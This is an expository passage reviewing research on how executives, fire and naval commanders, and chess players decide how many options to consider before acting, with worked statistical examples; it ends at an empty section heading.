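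A rule can stop being the best choice even if it works as well as ever. The café owner's overall average works as well after the seventh week as before, but she now has enough records to do better. To check whether a fuller method now works better than a simple one, she can run both on new cases and compare them where they disagree. Suppose they give different answers in 30 cases out of 200, and the fuller method is right in 22 of them. If the two were equally good, the fuller one would do at least that well less than 1% of the time. She should then switch, unless the extra correct answers are worth less than the effort of using the fuller method in all 200 cases.

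## Deciding how many alternatives to look for: executives

A senior manager usually has to find or create her own options, whereas buyers came to the house seller one after another. The manager therefore also decides how many options to develop before she chooses. Researchers have studied this mainly by interviewing managers about recent decisions.

### Options that somebody has to create

Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret (1976), in *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes*, analysed 25 important decisions, including an airline's choice of a new jet, a radio station's dismissal of a star announcer and a hospital's introduction of a new treatment. Teams of master's students collected the information. Each team studied one organization for three to six months and interviewed the people involved.

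The managers typically started with little understanding of the problem and only a vague idea of what a solution would look like. In 14 of the 25 cases, the organization developed a custom solution. In five it adapted a ready-made one, in two it used a ready-made one unchanged, and in four it had the solution from the start.

Comparing ready-made options costs little. An airline can ask three manufacturers about their jets, but a university that wants three full designs for a new laboratory must pay for two it will never build. Managers who commission only one finished plan may therefore be saving money sensibly, especially if they compared rough sketches first.

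Mintzberg and colleagues admit that their interviews missed some false starts and failed steps. If managers forgot the options they abandoned early, their search looks narrower in the study than it was.

### One option or several

*Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) drew on 356 decisions in medium-sized and large organizations in the United States and Canada. Nutt separately interviewed the person responsible for each decision and another participant, and kept only the cases where the two came to agree on what had happened. Two years after each decision took effect, he checked whether the organization was still using it.

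Managers developed several options in fewer than 20% of the decisions. Decisions with several options succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the rest. If there were about 70 such decisions, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time.

| How managers found their solution | Decisions | Still in use after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Started with an existing solution | 223 | 55% |
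| Copied one other organization | 25 | 59% |
| Combined ideas from several organizations | 21 | 71% |
| Searched the market once | 34 | 63% |
| Searched repeatedly, learning each time | 9 | 100% |
| Designed something new | 44 | 63% |

The perfect record for repeated searches comes from only nine cases. A method that works 72% of the time would succeed in all nine about one time in 20.

One of the failures began when another company offered an air-conditioning manufacturer a licence to sell a solar heat pump. In return, the manufacturer had to develop a key part, a heat wheel. It spent eight years looking for a suitable material and never found one. The chief executive did not consider a heat pump without the wheel, or other ways to heat and cool homes efficiently, and gave up only when energy prices fell.

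Popular accounts often present Nutt's results in a different form. In *Making great decisions* (2015), Chip Heath says that leadership teams consider exactly one alternative in 70% of important strategic decisions. IMD's *Rethinking out of the box* adds that over half of the one-option decisions failed, compared with less than a third of those with two or more. Nutt's own 1999 figures imply failure rates of 44% and 30%, a smaller benefit than in the popular version. *How to make better decisions* repeats a more dramatic claim, that leaders at one technology firm had six times as many "hits" when they considered two alternatives rather than one. The leaders were rating decisions made ten years earlier, and the ratio is possible only if at most one in six of their one-option decisions turned out really well.

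Nutt's measure of success is also narrower than it sounds. He counted a merger as successful if the firms completed it, whether or not it made money. He reports that decisions that stayed in use also tended to score higher on value, but considering a second option could keep a decision in use just by making it easier to defend. Nutt recommends considering more than one option partly because the rejected ones help to confirm the preferred one.

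### How entrepreneurs chose locations

In *Success from satisficing and imitation*, Berg (2014) interviewed business owners and senior managers about how they had chosen a location. He found that they, especially the successful ones, had considered surprisingly few places.

Berg (2010), an earlier version, reports that all 49 people had risked their own money on projects in the Dallas area, ranging from petrol stations to office towers. Nine had considered one location, eleven had considered two and twenty had considered three. Only one had considered as many as ten. All 49 described a threshold, such as a 10% annual return within two years. One developer noticed a piece of land while driving to play golf, worked out that it could return at least 20% a year within two or three years, and went ahead.

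Berg asked the executives whether the latest year's return was below, equal to or above what they had expected when they chose the site. Eight said below, 23 said equal and 18 said above. Executives with modest expectations do better on this measure, and it cannot show whether a fourth location would have earned more.

Berg also built a simple decision tree that predicted poor results for people who collected many kinds of information. Among those who did not imitate other firms, it predicted better results for those who considered few locations. The tree classified 45 of the 49 cases correctly, compared with 28 for a standard regression. But Berg did not test it on other businesses, and a tree built by someone who already has the data can fit 49 cases well partly by luck.

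Executives who consider only a few locations can still benefit from a lot of searching by other people. Of the 49 executives, 41 wanted to be near existing businesses, so they were relying on whatever those businesses had learned. Imitation was associated with better results among the 32 smaller projects and worse results among the 17 that cost over $1 million. Imitators can also overlook good places for years. Berg cites Starbucks, which opened a successful shop in Harlem after long ignoring similar neighbourhoods.

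### Faster teams with more options

In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) found that faster top management teams at eight American microcomputer firms considered more options than slower ones, the opposite of what we would expect if searching for options simply took time. She and her colleagues interviewed every member of each team in 1984–85 and reconstructed ten major decisions. Four teams took four months or less per decision, and the other four took six to eighteen months.

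The fast teams considered an average of 3.2 alternatives per decision, and the slow teams considered two. The difference is modest, and one of the five fast decisions also involved only two. The fast teams always examined their alternatives at the same time, while three of the four slow teams considered a second one only after the first had failed.

A firm that Eisenhardt calls Zap needed cash. Its executives negotiated with several possible partners while seeking bank loans, venture capital and a public share offering. When their preferred partner withdrew, they quickly made a deal with their second choice, and the whole decision took three months. Executives at Presidential, a firm that made decisions slowly, spent nine months on one product option. When that option fell through, they needed another five months to find a new one.

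Suppose that each option takes three months to investigate and has a 50% chance of falling through. A team that tries one at a time will need six months on average to find one that works. A team that investigates four together will know after three months whether any of them works, and the chance that all four fail is only 1 in 16. But the second team does twice as much work on average, because the first investigates only two options on average. Investigating the options together saves time only if the firm has enough people to do it.

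Eisenhardt found that fast teams could consider several options because they analysed each one quickly rather than deeply. Comparing options helped them see strengths and weaknesses sooner, and executives who had several options were less attached to any one of them. The fast teams also closely tracked current figures on sales, cash and engineering, so they had less to find out when a decision came up. If they could not agree, the chief executive chose, often with the manager most affected by the decision.

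The fast firms did better. Sales at one tripled in the following year, while one slow firm went bankrupt and another's sales fell by 30%. Eisenhardt calls this evidence tenuous because performance depends on many things. A capable team might think of more options, decide sooner and sell more computers, even if thinking of more options didn't cause the faster decisions or the higher sales.

### Whether extra options improve decisions

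The same problem affects Nutt's 14-point gap. Suppose that managers with plenty of support succeed 80% of the time and managers under pressure succeed 50% of the time, however many options they consider. If supported managers make a fifth of the one-option decisions and two-thirds of the decisions with more options, the success rates will be 56% and 70%, matching Nutt's figures even though the extra options made no difference.

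The true benefit of a second option could also be larger than 14 points. Managers may see no need for a second option when a decision is easy, and easy decisions should succeed more often.

Leaving out failed firms can also make quick choices look better than they are. Suppose 100 owners choose a site quickly and 100 search widely. Among the quick choosers, 40 go out of business and 60 meet their expectations. Among the wide searchers, 10 go out of business, 75 meet their expectations and 15 survive but fall short. A researcher who interviews only survivors will find that all the quick choosers met their expectations but only 83% of the wide searchers did, although wide search worked better overall. Berg's sample of well-placed owners could be biased in this way. Eisenhardt avoided some of this bias by studying her firms before one of them collapsed, and Nutt by following decisions for two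 years. But Nutt warns in his book *Why Decisions Fail* that managers tend to cover up failures that never become public.

Options are also hard to count. Executives at one of Eisenhardt's fast firms sometimes proposed alternatives they did not support, to start a discussion. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) question whether organizational decisions are separate, identifiable events. If a company ruled out foreign factories last year, this year's choice of a local site may look like a decision with one option.

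These field studies show that wider search often accompanies success, but not how much of the success it causes, because none of them randomly assigned the number of options managers considered. An experiment could settle this by asking randomly chosen managers to develop a second serious option before deciding. It would need about 180 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Nutt found.

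### Why executives stop at one option

A shortage of time explains less about how many alternatives executives look for than managers tend to suggest. Of the 23 decisions that Mintzberg and colleagues could date, 15 took a year or more. Nutt found that managers favoured speed even when they had no real deadline, and Eisenhardt's fast teams considered more options in an industry where delay could ruin a firm. But managers can be short of attention even during a long project. Dewett (2004), in *Creativity and strategic management*, argues that top teams think less creatively about alternatives when they face too many issues or when power is very unevenly divided.

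Nutt's interviews better support a political explanation. Managers feared looking indecisive, and their superiors often expected a solution as soon as a problem appeared. Once a chief executive had backed an idea, subordinates were reluctant to report that it was not working. Some managers used a decision to push through a project they already wanted. Stopping at one option may be a sound strategy for a manager whose career depends on seeming decisive, even if it is a poor one for her organization.

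A handful of the executives Berg interviewed said that looking at more properties would not have been worth it, though nobody described estimating the costs and benefits. *Heuristics as adaptive decision strategies in management* (Artinger, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) argues that simple rules can outperform complex analysis when managers have little reliable data. This is a good reason to analyse each option simply, but a weaker reason to consider only one, since Eisenhardt's fast teams analysed several options quickly.

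Of the four tests for telling a limit from a strategy, these studies come closest to the first, which changes the time or stakes. Managers with more time did not reliably consider more options, which suggests that a lack of time alone doesn't explain when they stopped looking. The most useful test would be to have someone else continue the search and see what they find. Without that test, we can't tell whether Berg's owners stopped at the right point or missed much better sites.

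### Signs of stopping too early or too late

The clearest warning sign is that someone proposed a solution before anyone had defined the problem. The heat pump company, for example, never asked what product would best complement its air-conditioning business. Defining the problem too narrowly can also limit the search, because managers who decide that they have an advertising problem look only for advertising solutions. An Ohio agency with a growing backlog of benefit claims reorganized its claims handling and only later discovered that a legal loophole had made more people eligible. In Nutt's sample, 70% of decisions that began with a stated objective were still in use after two years, compared with 56% of those that began with an idea.

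Another warning sign is that the executives compared their plan only with doing nothing. They should be able to name another serious way to reach the same goal and explain why they rejected it. If they copied the plan from elsewhere, they should also know why it worked there. The head of the University of Minnesota's medical centre studied how the equivalent centre in Iowa was governed, but the Iowa centre's structure depended on a state-wide monopoly on advanced care for the poor, which Minnesota's did not have.

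Searching further is probably a waste when the remaining options are unlikely to be much better and waiting is expensive. Suppose an owner has found a site where $500,000 would earn 20% a year. Another month of looking would cost her about $8,300 in lost profit. A site that earned 22% would bring in an extra $10,000 a year, or $50,000 over five years. Assuming the first site will still be available, she should keep looking only if her chance of finding the better one is above about one in six.

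Executives can also spend months on a decision without finding new options or learning anything that would change their choice. At Omicron, one of the slow firms in Eisenhardt's study, executives spent a year deciding whether to change strategy, without seriously considering what the new strategy should be, and then six more months choosing it. One executive said afterwards, "You don't know any more even though you wait."

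## Acting on the first workable option: fire and military commanders

The executives in Nutt's study often had months to look for a second option and didn't, while a fire commander may have less than a minute. In 1985, the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues began interviewing American fire commanders for the US Army, which wanted to know how experts decide under such pressure. The researchers expected commanders to have time to compare only two options, which they considered a radical idea.

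According to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, published by Klein's company ShadowBox Training, the first fire chief warned that the interview would be short. "I don't make decisions," he said, explaining that he just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that nobody had written it down.

### The fireground study

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports on interviews with 26 officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult or unusual incident. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and asked what he had noticed at each point, what else he could have done and why he had acted as he did. They collected accounts of 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. Across these 32 incidents they identified 156 decision points, moments at which the commander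 could have acted differently.

| How the commander chose | Oil pumping-station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized a familiar pattern | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Commanders handled 81% of the decision points by recognition. They remembered a particular earlier event in only three cases. One commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered one that had fallen during another fire, and moved the crowd back. Usually the commanders had fought so many similar fires that they no longer thought of any single one.

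Even when commanders compared options, they kept the comparison simple. One commander had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned. He could use what remained of the staircase or bring in a ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer. None of the commanders who compared options tried to think of more or scored the options on everything that mattered.

At the pumping station fire, by contrast, the chiefs compared options or constructed new ones at 12 of the 22 decision points. An oil tank had ruptured and caught fire in midwinter, producing a wall of flame over 50 feet high. Fire companies from six small towns had to work together at a site with no water and very little foam, and none of their chiefs had seen anything like it. They spent two days trying to work out what to do, then stopped firefighting on the third day to plan. Finally they brought in consultants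 who had fought such fires and saw immediately what was needed. Containing the fire took a week.

#### Time or familiarity

Commanders made 78% of all the decisions in less than a minute, so they may have acted on their first idea because they had no time for a second. Klein and colleagues also rated the time pressure at each decision point, which allows a rough check of this explanation. The results below exclude the pumping-station fire.

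| Time pressure | Decision points | Handled by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Situation stable, or might get worse | 42 | 83% |
| Commander about to lose control | 55 | 85% |
| Lives in immediate danger | 37 | 95% |

Commanders compared options only slightly more often when they had minutes to spare, which suggests that lack of time was not the main reason for acting without a comparison. Familiarity seems to have mattered more. When the situation might get worse but was not yet urgent, commanders relied on recognition at 33 of 40 decision points in the other incidents, but at only 7 of 16 at the pumping station.

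This is the first of the four tests for telling a limit from a strategy, and the result favours a strategy. But the test is imperfect because the interviewers judged the time pressure themselves, and because the chiefs at the pumping station mostly decided in groups, which have to discuss options aloud to reach agreement.

The pumping-station fire produced 12 of the 29 decisions that commanders did not make by recognition, not most of them, as ShadowBox Training says. The paper plays down the fire as untypical, but it may be the most useful incident in the study for someone judging a commander, because it shows where 20 years of experience was no longer enough to provide answers.

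### From recognition to action

Klein and colleagues called what they had found a recognition-primed decision. The commander recognizes the situation as typical, then checks and takes the first action it suggests. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, described the model in three levels, which can be written as four steps:

1. The commander recognizes a familiar kind of situation. She then knows which cues to watch, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what people usually do.
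2. If something happens that she didn't expect, she looks for another explanation of what is going on.
3. Unless the case is simple enough to act at once, she imagines carrying out the usual action in this particular place.
4. If it works in her imagination, she does it. If it almost works, she changes it. If she can't fix it, she rejects it and turns to the next most typical action.

The second step may have saved a crew's lives. A commander led his men into a burning house, found what looked like the centre of the fire at the back, and sprayed it with water, which had less effect than he expected. He backed off and tried again, and noticed that the house was getting very hot and quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute, the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement beneath them.

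The commander credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues explain more plainly that the heat, noise and effect of water did not fit together as they normally do in a house fire. This mismatch was enough for him to see that the fire was not the kind he had assumed, even though he did not know about the basement.

Another commander went through the third and fourth steps several times in under a minute. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign on a highway overpass, with two of his crew holding on to her. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastened from the front, and he saw that turning her over would endanger everyone. He rejected a second kind of strap for the same reason, and could not think of a simple way to attach it differently. Finally he remembered the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. These belts fasten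 from behind, and he ordered one without comparing it side by side with the others.

The belt, designed for firefighters in thick coats, was too big for the woman. She slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realized afterwards that he could have secured her with an ordinary rope. He had not considered her size when he imagined the rescue, and he had stopped searching before he reached the better option.

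#### Why the order of ideas matters

Gary Klein describes these commanders as satisficers who accept an option if it is workable and carries minimal risk. He and his colleagues thought Simon hadn't explained how people find a workable option without producing a long list. They proposed that experience lets people think of a good option first. *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on Klein's website, calls this the model's most critical assertion.

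The order in which options come to mind makes a large difference. Suppose there are ten possible actions and three would work. If a novice thinks of them in random order, her first idea will work 30% of the time, and she will have to examine 2.75 on average to find one that works. If an expert's first idea works 90% of the time, she rarely needs a second, so the same stopping rule would work much better for her.

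Whether she should then look further depends on how likely the fire is to get out of control while she thinks. Suppose that two minutes spent comparing options would raise her chance of choosing one that works from 90% to 95%. If there is a 10% chance that the fire gets out of control in those two minutes, her chance of success falls from 90% to 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90). She should compare options only if that risk is below about 5%.

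### Problems with the evidence

All of this evidence depends on what commanders remembered. Eleven of the 32 incidents had happened within the previous three months, but another eleven were at least three years old. People also can't always report how they reached a decision, and a commander who briefly weighed two options might forget the one he didn't use. Klein and colleagues reduced this risk by asking what the commander had seen and heard at each moment, not just why he had acted. They also asked about comparisons first, and turned to other explanations only when he insisted he had made none.

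The number of decision points is harder to defend. When a commander could think of no alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might foolishly have done, and sometimes suggested options themselves. In *Naturalistic Decision Making*, Klein (2008) defends counting such moments as decisions because a person can commit to one course of action without comparing it with the others that exist. This definition is reasonable, but it affects the percentages. If the only alternative at 60 of the 127 recognition points was a foolish one, leaving out those points would reduce the share handled by recognition from 81% to 70%.

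Classifying each incident took three to seven hours. Colleagues read and criticized each analysis, but the researchers did not formally check whether two people working separately would classify the decisions the same way. The published number of comparisons is 18 in one place and 16 in another.

Nobody scored whether the decisions were right, which is the most important limitation when judging whether commanders should have stopped at one option. Klein and colleagues noticed some errors of judgment, but they were studying how commanders decide rather than how well. The interviews can show that experts usually stop at one option, but not that a second option would have been no better. The researchers offered their results as a source of hypotheses rather than firm proof of the model.

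#### Watching commanders at work

Many later studies also have the problem of relying on memory. In *Decision-Making on Fire*, Van Doorn (2020) notes that most research on firefighting command uses training sessions or interviews after the event, and argues for recording decisions as they happen.

In a study published in 2015, Sabrina Cohen-Hatton, Philip Butler and Robert Honey fitted British fire commanders with helmet cameras at 33 incidents, then used the footage to prompt the commanders' accounts of their decisions. Commanders most often went straight from assessing the situation to acting, without an explicit planning stage. This supports the idea that they don't compare options. But the researchers found little sign that commanders thought ahead about the consequences of their actions, which is a problem for the claim that they imagine an action before taking it. They may do this too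 quickly for it to show up in the footage or their accounts, or they may skip it more often than the interviews suggested.

### Whether first ideas are good ones

To find out whether an expert's first idea is good, researchers need a task in which they can score every option, including the ones the expert rejects, as they can in chess and sport. *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) found that the first moves players thought of were much better than randomly chosen legal moves. This supports the claim that experience supplies a reasonable starting point, but beating chance is a low standard in chess because many legal moves are terrible.

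In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) asked handball players to think of their own options in game situations and then choose one. Buszard (2013) reports that 60% of the participants kept their first option, and that those who named one or two options made more correct decisions than those who named five or six.

The extra options may not have made the players choose worse. A player who has thought of five options still has the first one, so the others can hurt him only if he drops a better option for a worse one or runs out of time. Players may also name more options when a situation is confusing, and the confusion could cause both the long list and the mistakes.

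The benefit of going with a first idea also seems to depend on how good a chess player is. In 2022, Zoltán Medvegy and colleagues tested 34 players, including grandmasters. The players named about three moves per position, and quality fell from the first to the second to the third. Time pressure did not lower the quality of the best players' moves.

Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 92 mostly weaker players in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*. For each of four positions, players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to name others, and then four minutes to work out the consequences and make a final choice. This time, the first move was not reliably better than the later ones. Players kept it as their final choice in 37% of cases, about as often as they would have if they had picked at random from two or three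 moves.

Experts gave the moves these players chose in 15 seconds an average rating of 2.32, and the moves they chose with more time 2.93. This suggests that deliberation improved their choices, although Raab and colleagues conclude that the intuitive choices were no worse. The gain was larger in tactical positions, where a player must find a concrete move at once, than in strategic ones, where several long-term plans may be sound. Within this group, stronger players also named more moves than weaker ones, but the researchers had predicted the opposite.

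Together, these experiments support trusting the first idea of someone very skilled at the task. They give much less support for trusting the first idea of someone who is experienced but less skilled, and four chess positions are too few to show exactly how much skill is enough.

### Commanders at sea and on land

Military researchers found a pattern similar to Klein's. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, interviewed 31 experienced control room staff from American cruisers, where officers track aircraft and decide whether to fire on them. They analysed 183 decisions from 14 real incidents. When choosing an action, the officers generated 95% of their options through recognition and compared several options only 5% of the time.

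Of the 183 decisions, 103 were about what was happening rather than what to do. Officers either matched what they saw to a pattern they knew or built a story to explain it. A naval officer's most important search may therefore be for an explanation. She can stop that search too early, even if she then picks the right action for the situation she believes she is in.

These interviews share many of the weaknesses of the fireground study. In *Evidence of Naturalistic Decision Making in Military Command and Control*, Pascual and Henderson (1997) studied British command staff in controlled simulations, which relied less on memories of real events, and also reported evidence of this style of decision-making.

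Armies have traditionally taught officers to compare options. In the standard American planning process, staff officers develop and compare several courses of action before the commander picks one. Klein and the retired Marine officer John Schmitt proposed instead that the staff develop the commander's first idea into a full plan, testing and improving it as they go. In *The Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, Ross, Klein and colleagues report that planners who see this method often respond, "We're already doing this". The Swedish Army adopted a version of the method, and the Swedish National Defence College uses only that version to teach tactical planning.

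The planners' response suggests that officers tend to work on one option even when they have hours rather than seconds. It does not show that their plans are as good as those chosen by comparing several options. A fair test would give similar teams the same mission and the same amount of time, and have judges score the plans without knowing which method produced them. Developing one plan should at least leave the staff more time to find its faults, because a staff that divides six hours equally among three plans has two hours for each.

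#### The USS Vincennes

In July 1988, the USS *Vincennes*, one of the US Navy's most advanced cruisers, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Some crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's instruments recorded it climbing.

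Firing would have been an understandable response to a fighter about to attack, but the crew had misidentified the aircraft. A doctor can make the same kind of mistake by misdiagnosing a patient and then choosing the right treatment for the wrong disease. Considering more actions might not have helped the crew unless those actions included ways to find out what the aircraft was.

A situation can match a dangerous pattern well and still probably be harmless. Suppose that 1% of the aircraft approaching a ship are hostile, and that 80% of hostile aircraft and 4% of harmless ones look like attackers on the ship's screens. Of 10,000 aircraft, 80 hostile ones and 396 harmless ones will look like attackers, so only 17% of those that look like attackers are hostile. An officer who considers only how well an aircraft fits the pattern will be far too confident that it is hostile. The share of hostile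 aircraft may be much higher during a battle, but she still has to estimate it as well as look at the screen.

In his 1995 talk, Klein presented a review of 25 poor decisions. The most common cause was lack of experience, followed by lack of timely information. In the third kind of failure, recognition failed because the decision-maker had all the information she needed but explained away each piece that didn't fit her understanding of the situation. The commander in the burning house, by contrast, left when the evidence stopped fitting, even though he had no better explanation.

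### When to trust an expert's first idea

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgment, had good reason to distrust intuition. As a young man he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure that he could tell who would do well, but the results showed that his predictions were almost worthless. He and Klein spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein instead agreed on two conditions that an expert must meet before others should trust her intuition:

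- Her environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues. A building that is about to collapse probably gives some warning. A share price that is about to fall probably doesn't, because other investors would already have acted on any public sign.
- She must have had a good chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Experts can use cues they can't name. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that babies were developing serious infections before blood tests confirmed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses identified a range of signs, some of them not yet in the medical literature.

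People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them and made his predictions come true.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether an expert meets the two conditions. People tend to feel confident when the information they have tells a consistent story, even if the information is bad. Years of service are a better guide, but they can mislead because a person may be an expert in one part of a job and a novice in another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding. If a commander attends 50 fires a year and a certain warning sign appears in one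 fire out of 500, he will see it about twice in 23 years. That is too rarely to learn it from experience, so he will have to learn it from colleagues or simulations.

The same applies to naval crews. Kahneman and Klein count warfare among the activities that offer good cues despite great uncertainty, so it can meet the first condition. But few officers ever face a real air attack, and those who train in a simulator may learn to expect an attack whenever the screen looks threatening.

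Someone judging a commander's decision should therefore ask how many situations of this particular kind she had handled and whether she had soon learned how they ended. He should also ask what she expected to happen next and what she did when it didn't. Commanders can persist too long with a goal as well as with an explanation. When a restaurant fire threatened to spread through a downtown high-rise, one commander gave up the building and moved his crews to alleys where they could stop the fire. A subordinate strongly disagreed and wanted to keep fighting the original fire, but the commander thought that would have put the whole block at risk.

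If a situation is new to the commander, she has more reason to compare options or call in someone who has seen it before, as the chiefs at the pumping station eventually did. She may also have to explain her decision. Van Doorn describes a wildfire at Mann Gulch, Montana, in 1949, where the foreman, Wagner Dodge, burned a patch of grass and told his men to lie down in it so that the main fire would have nothing to burn there. Not all of them understood what he was doing, and many tried to outrun the fire and were overtaken. Dodge had found a good option under extreme pressure, but his men had no familiar pattern to help them recognize it.

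A formula often does better than an expert where cues are weak but some statistical pattern remains. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared the two. Formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, about equally accurate in 65 and less accurate in eight. However, a formula needs many similar past cases, which a commander facing a new kind of fire doesn't have.

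When there is more time, Klein recommends a "premortem" to check a plan without having to develop an alternative. The leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has failed disastrously, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. Each person then reads out a reason, starting with the leader, which makes it easier for subordinates to voice doubts.

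## Deciding how long to think: skill, ability and search

Chess players have ratings that measure their skill, and computer programs can score their moves, whereas nobody scored the decisions of Klein's fire commanders. Researchers can therefore use chess to check whether better players search less, more or differently.

The Elo system rates players by their results. A player rated 100 points above her opponent should win about 64% of the time. Class B players are rated 1600 to 1800, class A players 1800 to 2000, experts 2000 to 2200, and masters 2200 to 2400. Most grandmasters are rated above 2500.

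### De Groot's grandmasters

In a study published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players, including some of the best in the world, to think aloud while they chose a move. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players and one of de Groot's positions. The table gives averages for both studies. A move scores 5 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and depth counts the moves of both sides.

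| Players | Quality of move | Minutes taken | First moves considered | Positions examined | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot's grandmasters (5) | 4.8 | 9.6 | 4.2 | 35 | 5.4 |
| De Groot's experts (5) | 2.6 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 31 | 4.8 |
| Swiss masters (12) | 4.6 | 11.3 | 3.2 | 58 | 5.0 |
| Swiss experts (12) | 3.3 | 14.9 | 4.8 | 58 | 4.6 |
| Swiss class A (12) | 2.3 | 18.5 | 6.5 | 57 | 3.7 |
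| Swiss class B (12) | 2.5 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 34 | 2.9 |

De Groot's grandmasters chose much better moves than his experts after examining about the same number of positions. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess board for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but had little or no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The master had learned thousands of patterns. Chase and Simon explained the better moves by suggesting that these patterns also brought good moves to mind, so a master had less need to search for them.

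The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that de Groot had tested too few people to detect a difference in search, and the figures support his objection. With five players in each group and large differences between individuals, de Groot's results are compatible with grandmasters examining anywhere from 27 fewer positions than experts to 35 more.

### Where stronger players search more

In Gobet's larger sample, average search depth did rise with skill, by about 0.6 of a move for every 200 rating points. This was close to the 0.5 that Neil Charness had found in 1981 among weaker players. Masters considered half as many first moves as class A players and were more likely to go back over the same move several times in a row. They examined no more positions in total.

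Search depth explained only part of the masters' advantage. Ratings accounted for 29% of the variation in the quality of the chosen moves, but still accounted for 18% after Gobet controlled for how deeply and widely each player had searched. He thinks pattern recognition probably explained much of the rest, though he did not measure it directly.

Search may shrink again among the very best players. Pertti Saariluoma gave players ten minutes to find a move in positions that called for precise calculation. Players rated around 2200 searched most, examining 52 positions on average, while an international master and a grandmaster examined only 23. Gobet suggests that patterns bring sequences of moves to mind, which makes it easier to look further ahead, but also let a player judge a position on sight, so she can stop sooner. If players learn the sequences first and how to judge positions later,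 search will grow with skill and then decline.

The deepest search in Gobet's study illustrates the second effect. A class A player followed one line for 23 moves, further than any master, and stopped only when he reached a very simple endgame. Gobet's explanation is that the player could not judge the earlier positions and so did not know when to stop, though an observer might have taken the long search for a sign of ability.

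How far players search also depends on the position. In the one Gobet used, a player who knew enough could establish that White was winning without looking more than nine moves ahead, so a master had little reason to look further. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) chose more complex positions and found that stronger players searched much deeper and faster. Strong masters sometimes examined ten times as many positions as players in earlier studies. The same players could also make good decisions within ten seconds, and Campitelli and Gobet concluded that skilled players search as much as the problem requires. In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011) ran de Groot's experiment again. Their results supported his overall, though stronger players searched faster.

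#### Measuring depth without asking players to talk

Players who think aloud may leave out much of what they consider. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, estimated how far ahead players planned by fitting a computer model to each person's moves. The game was like noughts and crosses, but players tried to get four pieces in a row on a board of four rows and nine columns. The model gives a position a rough score by counting features such as three pieces in a row, searches ahead along the most promising lines, and sometimes misses a feature, as people do.

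Thirty people who practised a game against a computer over five sessions improved by about 90 rating points, enough to beat their former selves about 63% of the time. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. By the last session, players were planning about one move further ahead while playing faster. The same pattern appeared among 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games on their phones.

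The finding that players plan further ahead with practice is more certain than the estimates of how far ahead they plan. The model estimated that players look four to six moves ahead, more than they reported, partly because it often keeps searching after its choice has settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave the model a more sensible stopping rule, the estimates fell, but depth still increased with practice.

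### Whether more thinking improves the move

Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) compared the first move that chess players mentioned with the one they chose after thinking for up to five minutes. Stronger players had better first moves, but both groups tended to improve on them in complex positions. The stronger group's ratings averaged about 2200, well below grandmaster level.

In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy and colleagues (2022) found that time pressure did not hurt the best chess players they tested, ten masters with an average rating of about 2500. Across all players, average move quality on a scale from 1 to 5 rose from 3.05 after 15 seconds to 3.36 after several more minutes, and the improvement came from those rated below 2400. However, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and ten masters facing four positions are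 too few to rule out that extra time helped masters slightly. According to the news site Silicon Canals, a study of about 200 million online moves found that extra time improved play, and that masters sometimes gained more from it than less experienced players.

More time can also fail to help because attention slips. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 people a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With 20 seconds, players planned about 0.6 of a move further ahead than with 5, but they played no better. The model suggests that they also overlooked more features, which cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead.

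#### Why grandmasters' slow moves are worse

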